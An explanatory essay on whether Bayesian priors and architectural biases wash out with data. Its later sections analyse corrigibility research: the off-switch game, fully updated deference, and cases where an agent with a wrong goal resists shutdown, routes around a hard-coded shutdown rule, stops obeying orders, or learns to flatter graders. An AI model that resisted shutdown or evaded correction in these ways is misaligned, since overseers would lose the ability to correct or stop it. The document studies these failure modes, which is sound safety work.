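# Whether built-in priors wash out with data or persist as hard architectural limits

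## What is the difference between a built-in preference and a built-in limit?

Endlessly many rules fit any finite set of examples, so something besides the examples must make a machine-learning system prefer one rule over others that fit equally well. Researchers call this an inductive bias. The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). He also proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise.

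More data can overcome some built-in biases but not others. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of linear regression and nearest-neighbour prediction. Linear regression fits a straight line to the data, so if the data follow a curve, it will still return a straight line after a million points. Nearest-neighbour prediction answers each new case by looking at the most similar cases in the training set. It assumes that similar cases have similar answers, but this assumption causes less error as more examples fill in the gaps.

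Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the updating of probabilities, gives the difference an exact form. A learner begins with a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the data in question. Each hypothesis has a likelihood, the probability it gives to the data that then turned up. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that everything adds up to one, yields the posterior, the learner's probabilities after updating:

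posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

A built-in preference, or soft prior, makes some options less likely but leaves all of them possible. A hard limit removes options altogether, so that no setting of the learned parameters can restore them. In probability terms, the difference depends on the prior's support, which is the set of hypotheses given more than zero probability. A hypothesis inside the support can become probable given enough evidence, even if its prior is tiny. A hypothesis outside it stays at zero whatever the data, because zero times any likelihood is zero. A bias washes out when it loses influence on the learner's beliefs or behaviour as data accumulate.

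### One coin, two learners

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two learners try to estimate that rate from tosses.

Learner A starts with a Beta(20,80) prior, which works like 100 imaginary earlier tosses with 20 heads and 80 tails, so its starting estimate is 0.20. It updates by adding the real tosses to the imaginary ones, so after h heads in n tosses the estimate is (20 + h)/(100 + n). The prior is quite confident and badly wrong, since the true rate is more than twelve standard deviations above its mean, but it still gives every rate between 0 and 1 some probability.

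Learner B allows only rates up to 0.5 and starts with all of them equally likely.

| Tosses | Heads | Learner A's estimate | Learner B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Learner A's hundred imaginary tosses affect its estimate a good deal after a hundred real tosses, but hardly at all after a hundred thousand. Learner B's estimate settles at 0.5 and stays there. Its posterior also becomes very narrow, and after 100,000 tosses practically all of its probability lies within one ten-thousandth of 0.5. Nothing in the posterior reveals the error, which is common when a learner is misspecified, meaning that its hypotheses do not include the truth.

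For roughly the first 140 tosses, though, Learner B is more accurate. A mild limit can do less harm than a stubborn preference while data are scarce. The limit does more harm only in the long run, and how long that takes depends on how strong the preference was.

### Preferences and limits in neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Its architecture is the fixed structure that determines how the weights combine, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and developers train it in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text. Midtraining, an optional stage, continues on a smaller, selected set of documents. Post-training then trains the model to behave as an assistant and to do particular tasks, often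 with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so the "prior" depends on which data are in question. For post-training, the prior includes everything the model learned in pretraining. The word is partly an analogy here, because an ordinary network holds a single setting of its weights rather than a probability for every possible setting.

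The analogy is closest where training adds a penalty to the error. Weight decay, a routine technique, penalises large weights, and *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes it as effectively a Gaussian prior over the weights, a bell curve centred on zero. This is because taking logarithms turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a squared term, so finding the most probable weights means minimising the error plus a penalty on squared weights.

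The position paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the soft/hard distinction for networks. It contrasts restriction biases, which shrink the set of functions a model can represent, with soft inductive biases, which keep the set large and favour some functions in it. Its standard example of a restriction is the convolutional network, which is designed for images. Two changes turn a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, into a convolutional one. The first deletes most of the connections, so that each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. The second forces the remaining weights to be identical from patch to patch, so that shifting the image shifts the response correspondingly. Training on more images can't restore the deleted connections or allow the shared weights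 to differ.

Wilson then builds the same bias in soft form. Keep the fully connected network whole, and add a penalty on the connections that a convolutional network lacks and on any difference between weights that it would share. In one simple version:

loss = data fit + λ × (squares of the extra connections + squared differences between would-be shared weights)

When λ is zero, this is a plain fully connected network. As λ grows, the solutions come to resemble a convolutional network, but at any finite λ enough evidence can still move the weights away from that structure. A soft preference like this can wash out with data, but whether it does depends on how λ is set relative to the data-fit term. If a developer sums the error over examples and keeps λ fixed, the preference loses influence as examples accumulate. If the developer instead averages the error and keeps λ fixed, the preference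 stays equally strong relative to the data-fit term.

Wilson goes further and calls restriction biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He compared three polynomials on three curve-fitting problems of varying complexity: a quadratic, which can bend only once; an unrestricted 15th-order polynomial; and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rose with the order of each term, so that it used complicated terms only when the data required them. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every data size. This is a toy problem, and the penalty suited it. Wilson also cites 2021 work by Finzi and colleagues, who turned hard symmetry constraints into soft preferences. For molecules, whose identity doesn't change when they are rotated, a soft preference for that symmetry worked as well as building it into the model. Where the data had a symmetry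 only approximately, or not at all, the soft version did significantly better.

There is also a theoretical argument, and it shows the role of the support rather neatly. Older measures of a learner's capacity, such as the VC dimension, penalise the size of the whole set of hypotheses, which makes restriction look like the natural remedy for overfitting. Wilson relies instead on a bound that penalises a hypothesis h only for its own prior probability P(h). For errors measured between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

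error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

For a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million and δ set at 5%, the last term is about 0.09 with 1,000 examples and about 0.009 with 100,000. A low prior affects the term only through its logarithm, and more data shrink that effect. If the prior is zero, the term is infinite at every n. As Wilson points out, the prior in this bound need not be the learner's own. The formula guarantees how well a chosen hypothesis will do on new cases of the same kind, but it doesn't explain how training came to choose it.

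### Is every bias secretly hard?

Linguists have argued over whether the distinction means anything. For decades, many held that children can learn grammar only because the mind rules out most conceivable grammars in advance. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) disputed this in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, citing Wilson's paper to argue that an inductive bias need not come from restrictions on which hypotheses a learner can consider. In a commentary published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski objected that Wilson's soft biases are really "a set of hidden 'hard' biases". Their list includes a fixed class of computable hypotheses, a fixed prior over description lengths tied to the architecture, the assumptions of independent samples and bounded losses, and various limits on capacity. They added that a bias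 is justified only to the extent that it matches the tasks the learner will meet, which nobody knows in advance.

Futrell and Mahowald (April 2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answered that this use of the terms makes them trivial. No neural network can represent an uncomputable hypothesis, so in that sense every possible learner has a hard constraint. They argued that large networks surprised people because what they learn depends less on the outer limits of the hypothesis space than on the soft preferences inside it. On the question of match, their empirical answer is that language models seem to favour patterns in which nearby words carry most of the information about each other, and human languages have that property.

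In a 2016 experiment that Wilson discusses, Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks could perfectly fit images with randomly assigned labels, and that the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. A network that can memorise random labels rules out very few relevant solutions, so whatever makes it generalise on real labels must be a preference among the solutions it allows.

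Heinz and Rawski's list also groups together things that behave differently under training. A prior over description lengths gives long hypotheses little probability, but not zero, so it is soft by definition. Independent samples and bounded losses are assumptions of a theorem, and a network can keep learning when they don't hold. The fixed hypothesis class is a hard limit, and the commentators are right that every learner has one. But whether it matters depends on which hypotheses it excludes. Learner B's ceiling at 0.5, for example, would have been harmless for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. We therefore learn little from calling a bias "hard" unless we also name the behaviour it excludes, and a safety measure has to exclude the dangerous behaviour.

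### Three meanings of "washing out"

Even a soft prior can wash out in one respect and persist in another, so people who disagree about whether priors wash out are sometimes talking about different things.

The claim that priors wash out may mean that as two learners with different priors see more of the same data, their posterior beliefs converge until both put nearly all their probability on the same hypothesis. This happens to Learner A and any other learner that allows every rate.

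It may instead be about behaviour on cases like those in the data, which is a weaker requirement. Two networks can give the same answers to every ordinary question but have different weights, since swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence that the underlying hypotheses agree.

The most demanding claim is about behaviour on cases the data never covered. Suppose all the tosses happen by day, and someone asks what the coin will do at night. One hypothesis holds that it lands heads 70% of the time at any hour, another that it lands heads 70% of the time by day and 10% at night. Both give every daytime toss the same probability, so even after a billion tosses, the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities is the one the learner started with. The prior therefore decides the answer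 for good, even though both hypotheses are in its support and neither a limit nor stubbornness is involved.

Large networks are often in this position. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that a network with more weights than data has infinitely many settings that fit the training set exactly and disagree elsewhere. The architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and the choice of when to stop together select among them, and none of these comes from the data. Arbel and colleagues note that networks trained to tell cats from dogs sometimes go by the background of the picture. That rule may score as well as the proper one on photographs like the training set, but it could mistake a cat on a lawn for a dog. A developer can't simply look up which way a given network will lean, because, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026),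 the field has no precise way to compare the biases of two architectures other than to train and test them.

Researchers have proposed building safety into AI systems both as preferences and as limits. One proposal is to teach good dispositions early, in pretraining or midtraining, so that later stages start from a model already inclined towards them. Another is to make a system uncertain about its own goals, so that it treats human correction as information about what it should do. A third is to limit hidden computation by choosing architectures that can only carry out long reasoning through text that people can read.

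## How much evidence does it take to overwhelm a prior?

Learner A began with a confident and badly mistaken belief about its coin, and a thousand tosses removed most of the mistake. Bayes' rule lets us work out in advance how much evidence such a correction needs. Take any two hypotheses, H and K, and divide the posterior of one by the posterior of the other. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

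posterior odds of H against K = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and if the observations are independent, each one adds its own term:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(observation | H) / P(observation | K)]

The prior enters this sum once, at the start, while the evidence keeps growing. When H is true, the average addition per observation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between H and K, the average evidence in log-probability that favours the true distribution over its rival. It is above zero whenever the two hypotheses give the data different probabilities. To bring H up to even odds therefore takes about

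n ≈ log(prior odds against H) / KL divergence per observation

Squaring the prior odds against a true hypothesis only doubles the data needed to overcome them. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we compare that hypothesis, H, with the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on H by 0.6/0.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, a head adds 0.182 to the log odds and a tail subtracts 0.223. The average gain is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or 0.0201 nats a toss. A prior of one in a million starts H at log odds of −13.8 nats, so it reaches even odds after about 690 tosses. A prior of one in a trillion starts it at −27.6 nats, so it needs about 1,370 tosses.

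These figures are averages, and single tosses are noisy. The evidence from one toss has a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, ten times its mean, so the number of tosses the one-in-a-million hypothesis needs to reach even odds typically varies by about 260 in either direction.

The quality of the evidence matters far more than the size of the prior. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time instead of 60%, the average gain falls to 0.0002 nats a toss, and the one-in-a-million prior takes about 69,000 tosses to overcome. Making a built-in preference more extreme therefore does little to help it last, but it lasts much longer if the later data hardly bear on it.

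### Four convergence theorems

Most learners consider more than two hypotheses, and often a continuum of them. Statisticians and philosophers have long claimed that priors wash out in these cases too. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions" (quoted in Zaffora Blando, *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*). Four theorems support such claims, each under its own conditions.

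Doob's theorem, from 1949, applies when a learner's observations are independent draws from one of the distributions it considers possible, and different hypotheses imply different distributions. The posterior then concentrates on the truth, except perhaps when the truth belongs to a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives zero total probability. These conditions are mild, but the guarantee is limited because the learner's own prior determines which exceptions count as negligible.

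Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem applies to any particular truth that meets two conditions. First, the prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses close to the truth, however narrowly we define "close" in terms of KL divergence. Second, some statistical test must be able to separate the truth from the hypotheses the learner should reject, with an error rate that goes to zero as data accumulate. If both hold, the posterior probability of those hypotheses also goes to zero. As in the coin example, distant hypotheses lose a fixed amount of log-probability per observation while close ones lose hardly any, so the close ones come to dominate the posterior as long as their prior probability was positive.

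For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also gives the shape of the posterior. It requires that the likelihood vary smoothly with the parameters, that the data can identify them, that their true value lie inside the allowed range rather than on its edge, and that the prior density be continuous and positive around that value. As data accumulate, the posterior then approaches a bell curve centred on the best estimate from the data alone. For a coin with true heads rate p, the curve after n flips is centred on the observed share of heads and has variance p(1 − p)/n, neither of which depends on the prior.

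The Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 compares two learners who see the same data. Zaffora Blando interprets its condition, absolute continuity, as requiring one learner to be at least as dogmatic as the other, meaning that it rules out everything the other rules out. That learner then assigns probability 1 to their forecasts merging. If both rule out exactly the same events, both assign probability 1 to merging. The theorem covers forecasts of the entire future, including the long-run share of heads in a series of coin tosses, so merging is slower than one might expect.

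QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but they still disagree by 0.23 about the probability of some long-run event, down from 0.99 at the start. This larger gap shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of tosses, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers this case, but the Blackwell–Dubins theorem strictly doesn't, because both learners spread their probability over a continuum and give zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.65.

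QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins with rates drawn from the sceptic's prior, a case the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does cover. The average gap was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. It closed most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, where the optimist's prior has almost no density. The theorem only describes the limit, so it doesn't guarantee a small gap after any particular number of tosses.

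*Essays on Learning and Induction* (Michael Nielsen, 2019) traces a philosophical complaint about these results to Clark Glymour and John Earman. They objected that the theorems prove only that Bayesian learners expect their beliefs to converge to the truth, which is weaker than proving that the beliefs will converge. The complaint applies to the theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins when the only probabilities in play are the learners' own. Schwartz's theorem and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem avoid it by fixing the truth independently, but applying them then requires knowing that the truth meets their conditions. Nielsen showed that for beliefs to settle with certainty, rather than "almost surely", the prior probabilities of the things learned must stay above some fixed positive number. A long series of coin tosses usually breaks that condition, because any particular sequence becomes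 less probable as it lengthens.

### Do ratios wash out as well as differences?

Alexander Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, argued that the usual claim that priors wash out is false or at least deeply misleading. If Sam gives a proposition a probability of 0.1 and Jennifer gives it 0.9, and they see the same evidence and agree on what each piece is worth, Jennifer will be at 0.999988 by the time Sam reaches 0.999. These numbers are close, but Sam's probability that the proposition is false is about 81 times Jennifer's. The gap between their log-odds stays at 4.39 however much evidence they see, because the same evidence adds the same amount to both.

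One commenter replied that the simplest way to compare two probabilities is to subtract one from the other, and that this difference does go to zero. Pruss answered that subtraction is a poor measure, since the step from 0.95 to 1 is much bigger than that from 0.50 to 0.55. Another commenter had always taken "washing out" to mean only that the evidence pushes everyone in the same direction and leaves them on the same side of 0.5, and Pruss conceded that this commenter might have had the better education.

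Both measures are legitimate, and which one matters depends on the decision. For most purposes, 0.999 and 0.999988 lead to the same choice. But if acting on a false proposition would cost a million dollars, Sam should expect to lose $1,000 on average and Jennifer about $12, so Sam might pay for a precaution that Jennifer would skip. When a rare error would be catastrophic, different priors can keep affecting behaviour long after the beliefs look identical. The gap of 4.39 nats is equivalent to about 220 tosses' worth of evidence for someone testing the 60% coin against the fair one. Jennifer's lead stays at 220 tosses as data accumulates, so it is large after 300 tosses but trivial after a million.

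### When the prior is the safeguard

So far, washing out has been helpful because it lets learners recover from mistaken priors. It becomes a problem when safety depends on the agent's initial uncertainty.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. Under their definition, as restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed removing that reason by making the agent pursue what a human wants while leaving it unsure what that is.

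In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which the robot doesn't know. It can act at once, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, and the human then either lets it proceed or presses the off switch. A rational human who knows U will press the switch only if U is negative, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. What the robot gains by deferring is the difference between this and its best choice on its own:

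value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero, giving each some probability. The human's decision gives the robot free information about whether the action is a good idea.

If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. In the table, the mean is 1, so the robot expects its action to be good. The last column shows how often the human can pick the wrong option, at random, before the robot does better by acting without asking.

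| Standard deviation of U | Chance that U is negative | Value of deferring | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

Cutting the standard deviation of the robot's belief from its starting value of 1 to 0.25 makes deferring to the human about 46,000 times less valuable. Fifteen pieces of evidence about the human's wishes are enough to do this, if each is as informative as the robot's starting belief. Each piece adds to the log-odds that the action is good, so the chance of a justified objection shrinks roughly exponentially, and the benefit of asking shrinks with it.

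With a perfectly rational human, the robot in the bottom row still has no reason to disable its off switch, but it has almost no reason to keep it either. A very small loss from waiting, or a human who errs once in half a million decisions, is enough to make disabling the switch the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider some of this desirable. They give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

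The exact figures in the table depend on the bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and criticises the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. A robot that kept assigning a small probability to disaster as data came in would value human approval for longer than the robot in the table.

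A designer could try to keep the robot uncertain by making it underestimate how reliable its evidence is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preference. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A developer under commercial pressure would therefore have a reason to remove the extra uncertainty.

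### Obedience falls as the robot learns

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn preferences from the orders it receives. The human knows how much weight each feature of an outcome deserves and usually gives the best order, making worse mistakes less often. The robot infers the weights from the orders so far, then does what is best according to its estimate, even if that differs from the latest order.

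They measured obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features, obedience fell as the robot learned, until the robot followed only optimal orders. They also proved that any robot whose estimate converges on the human's true preferences ends up behaving this way. If 20% of the human's orders are wrong, such a robot ends up disobeying that 20%, and if none are wrong, it ends up always obeying.

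The robot now serves the human's preferences better than blind obedience would. Milli and colleagues proved that an optimal robot with a correct model never does worse, on average, than one that follows every order. But by the end, the robot no longer defers in any useful sense, because it follows orders when it already agrees with them.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, turned this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against that theory. The AI can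 expect only half of the achievable value if it picks one of the two remaining theories, so it seems better to accept shutdown and let people, who know what they want, pursue it themselves.

However, the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. By its own standards, this is better than accepting shutdown. And if people want neither paperclips nor staples, no answer they give will lead the AI to conclude that.

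The off-switch game doesn't let the robot investigate U by itself, because the human's decision is its only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this as an important limitation. Suppose instead that the robot can discover U by itself, but doing so reduces its payoff by c. Investigating and then deciding alone is worth E[max(U, 0)] − c, which is the value of asking a perfect overseer minus c. If the overseer sometimes errs and c is small, investigating alone is the better choice. Even before it has finished learning, a robot that can foresee one day knowing enough to act alone has a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from reaching that point.

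One could reply that losing deference is harmless if the agent has learned the right goal. In the bottom row of the table, the action would be bad for the human about three times in 100,000, so an overseer who pressed the switch would nearly always be making a mistake. But even an agent that is completely certain about the goal may still have some reason to listen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can know exactly what the human values and still lack a fact about the world that the human has.

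Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, one of the inventors of the approach, debated the point with Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell argued that designing a procedure for learning values is progress over writing the values down by hand, just as writing a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. In his picture, the AI starts from a weak prior and gradually converges on what people want. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than human values themselves. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, having learned that goal from people won't make the AI accept shutdown.

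Both sides accept that deference fades as the agent learns, and that this is fine if the agent reaches the right conclusions. They disagree about what happens if it doesn't, and about how long it will stay uncertain. The coin arithmetic favours neither side on the second question. If human behaviour is only weak evidence of human values, like tosses of a 51% coin, an agent could stay uncertain enough to defer for a long time. But a more capable agent can also gather evidence faster, so this safeguard may weaken as agents become more capable and their mistakes more harmful.

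### What if the agent learns the wrong goal?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the designers have made an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

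A robot with this error is properly uncertain about the human's preferences, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The harmful combination, a faulty robot and a human who will suffer the loss of 50, occurs 5% of the time and lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected result is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

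In Carey's worked cases the mistake is in the reward function, but he adds that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". Either mistake keeps the agent's beliefs from converging on the truth, so the theorem that deferring and learning serve the human no longer applies. This weakens the reply that it is harmless for the agent to stop deferring, because people want an off switch mainly for when everything else has failed, such as when an agent has confidently learned the wrong goal.

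Carey then tried a hard limit. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes, the human can win by ordering the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But this holds only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the command takes effect. When Carey added a way around it, the faulty robot took the detour and the expected result became negative again. A large reward for shutting down made the robot shut down even when it was working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down worked if the detour slightly reduced its reward, but failed if the detour slightly increased it. The hard-coded rule limited what the robot did in one state of the world, but its beliefs and goals still determined its behavior everywhere else. Carey concluded that designers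 should aim for a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, in an agent with no incentive to remove it.

Milli and colleagues studied a subtler error, in which the robot's model omits some of the features that people care about. Such a robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order blindly. They proposed that the robot obey its first ten orders regardless, and test whether its model can explain each one individually. If the model fails to explain too many of them, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this recovered much of the lost performance when features were missing, and didn't reduce long-run performance when none were.

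The check only catches errors that lead to surprising orders, and Carey described an error that doesn't. In the example, a robot's model treats two different actions as the same, and the robot always performs the worse one. It will see the human choose "that action" every time, conclude that its predictions are perfect, and end its trial period with full confidence. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently. Later, *Human Control* (2023) proved that a value-learning agent will shut down when it should under four conditions. Two of the conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

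Milli and colleagues also found that extra, irrelevant features did much less harm than missing ones. A robot with too many features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it eventually reached the best possible performance. The log-odds rule suggests why. Spreading a prior evenly over a million times as many hypotheses puts each one only 13.8 nats further behind, and informative data can soon make that up. But no amount of data can restore a hypothesis that the designers left out.

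## When does a prior outlast any amount of evidence?

The convergence theorems all have conditions, and when one fails, a prior can keep its influence forever, even if the learner updates perfectly and passively receives its data. The simplest case is a prior that excludes the true hypothesis, but a prior can also outlast the evidence when it rules out no hypothesis.

### Zero stays zero

Cook (2008), in *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell*, compares a musician who identifies composers correctly ten times out of ten with a drunk who correctly predicts ten coin tosses out of ten. Most people find the musician's claim more credible beforehand, and they still should afterwards, even though the results make both claims more likely. How likely the drunk's claim becomes depends on the probability it started with. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten tosses right, so someone who gave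 the drunk a one-in-a-million chance of being infallible should raise it to about one in a thousand. After thirty correct calls, that person should put the odds at about a thousand to one in the drunk's favour. Someone who started at exactly zero would still be at zero after thirty million correct calls.

The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice against priors of 0 or 1 "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that a probability of zero corresponds to log odds of minus infinity, and each observation adds only a finite amount.

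The rule needs care when the hypotheses form a continuum. Learner A gives zero probability to every exact heads rate, including 0.7, yet its estimate converges on 0.7. As the philosopher Gordon Belot explains in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), convergence depends on whether the prior gives some probability to every region around the truth, however small the region. David Freedman proved in 1963 that meeting this condition is enough for a learner to converge on the truth when there are finitely many outcomes, as with coins and dice.

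A prior can outlast any amount of evidence even if it gives every finite string of data some probability. Suppose a learner is certain that a sequence of bits comes from a fair coin, and it sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for a million bits. These data don't contradict its belief, because a fair coin could produce them. But a fair coin has zero probability of repeating a pattern forever, so the learner remains certain that the pattern will break, and it still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0.

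When there are uncountably many hypotheses, every prior gives zero probability to some set that contains all but a negligible part of them. Belot calls a set of hypotheses negligible if it consists of countably many pieces, each so thin that every region, however small, contains a smaller region that doesn't overlap the piece. Every such prior therefore excludes some possibilities, and the practical question is which ones.

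### The nearest permitted imitation

If a learner's prior rules out the truth, more data can only shift its belief among the hypotheses the prior allows. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set that depends on the model, the prior's support and the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* for models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior concentrates near the permitted hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

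This is why Learner B ended up at its ceiling of 0.5 when the true rate was 0.7. Each toss favours 0.5 over 0.4 by about 0.10 nats on average. After 100 tosses, the evidence typically favours 0.5 by about 26,000 to one, even though both rates are wrong.

If a designer considers the true rate of 0.7 dangerous and forbids everything strictly between 0.65 and 0.75, the learner settles on 0.65, because its divergence from the truth is 0.0056 nats a toss, against 0.0064 for 0.75. This moves the learner's forecasts by only five percentage points, so the limit achieves very little if the hypothesis was dangerous because its rate was high. Learner B's ceiling keeps every forecast at or below 0.5, whatever the data, but its best hypothesis loses 0.082 nats a toss, about fifteen times as much as the best one under the narrow limit. A limit that changes behaviour meaningfully also reduces accuracy,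 and a developer will be tempted to loosen it.

Anyone who tried to bar an AI system from learning the rule "say whatever the graders like" would face the same problem. If the training data reflect the graders' approval, the system will move to the permitted rule that best predicts approval. That might be "say what people like the graders usually believe", which would lead to much the same flattery. KL divergence measures only how well a hypothesis fits the data, so the closest imitation could be harmless or just as dangerous as the original. To exclude a danger, a designer therefore has to identify and exclude its imitations too.

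Berk showed that the final set may contain several hypotheses, and that the posterior need not converge at all. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner allows only heads rates of 0.3 and 0.7. The two are equally far from the truth, so the tosses favour neither on average. Each head adds 0.85 nats to the log odds on 0.7 and each tail subtracts the same, which makes the log odds a random walk. By the ten-thousandth toss, they are typically about 85 nats from zero. About 96% of the time, the learner then assigns more than 99% probability to one of its two wrong hypotheses. Chance determines which one, and the favoured hypothesis will keep switching forever, at longer and longer intervals.

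### When the truth has a chance and still loses

Freedman found that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can mislead the learner even if the truth is in its support, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to every region around the truth. In fact, Belot reports that for any two hypotheses, some prior has the first in its support but leads the learner to become certain of the second when the first is true.

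In one example of this, a machine prints whole numbers, and the chance that a number exceeds k is one over the square root of k + 1. The learner gives half its prior to a false hypothesis, which has a fourth root in place of the square root, and the other half to cut-off copies of the true distribution. Copy k keeps the true probabilities up to k, rescaled to sum to one, and gives larger numbers zero probability. Each copy gets half as much prior as the one before it. Copies with high enough cut-offs are arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so it is in the prior's support.

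Each printed number adds, on average, about 0.19 nats of evidence for the truth over the rival, so 100 numbers yield about 19 nats. But the machine sometimes prints enormous numbers, which rule out every copy with a lower cut-off. About half the time, the largest of 100 numbers exceeds 20,000. The copies that remain after a number that size began with a combined prior of about 2 to the power of −20,000, a handicap of nearly 14,000 nats. After 1,000 numbers, the evidence is typically ten times as strong but the handicap is a hundred times as large, so the learner becomes certain of the rival.

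The outcome depends on how fast the prior shrinks. If it shrank in proportion to 1/k² instead of halving at each step, the handicap after 100 numbers would be about 10 nats, and the copies would soon overcome it. Both priors are soft, since they give every copy some probability, but the steeper one has the lasting effect of a hard limit. The log-odds rule from the simple coin case doesn't help the learner here, because the evidence keeps ruling out the hypotheses with the smallest handicaps.

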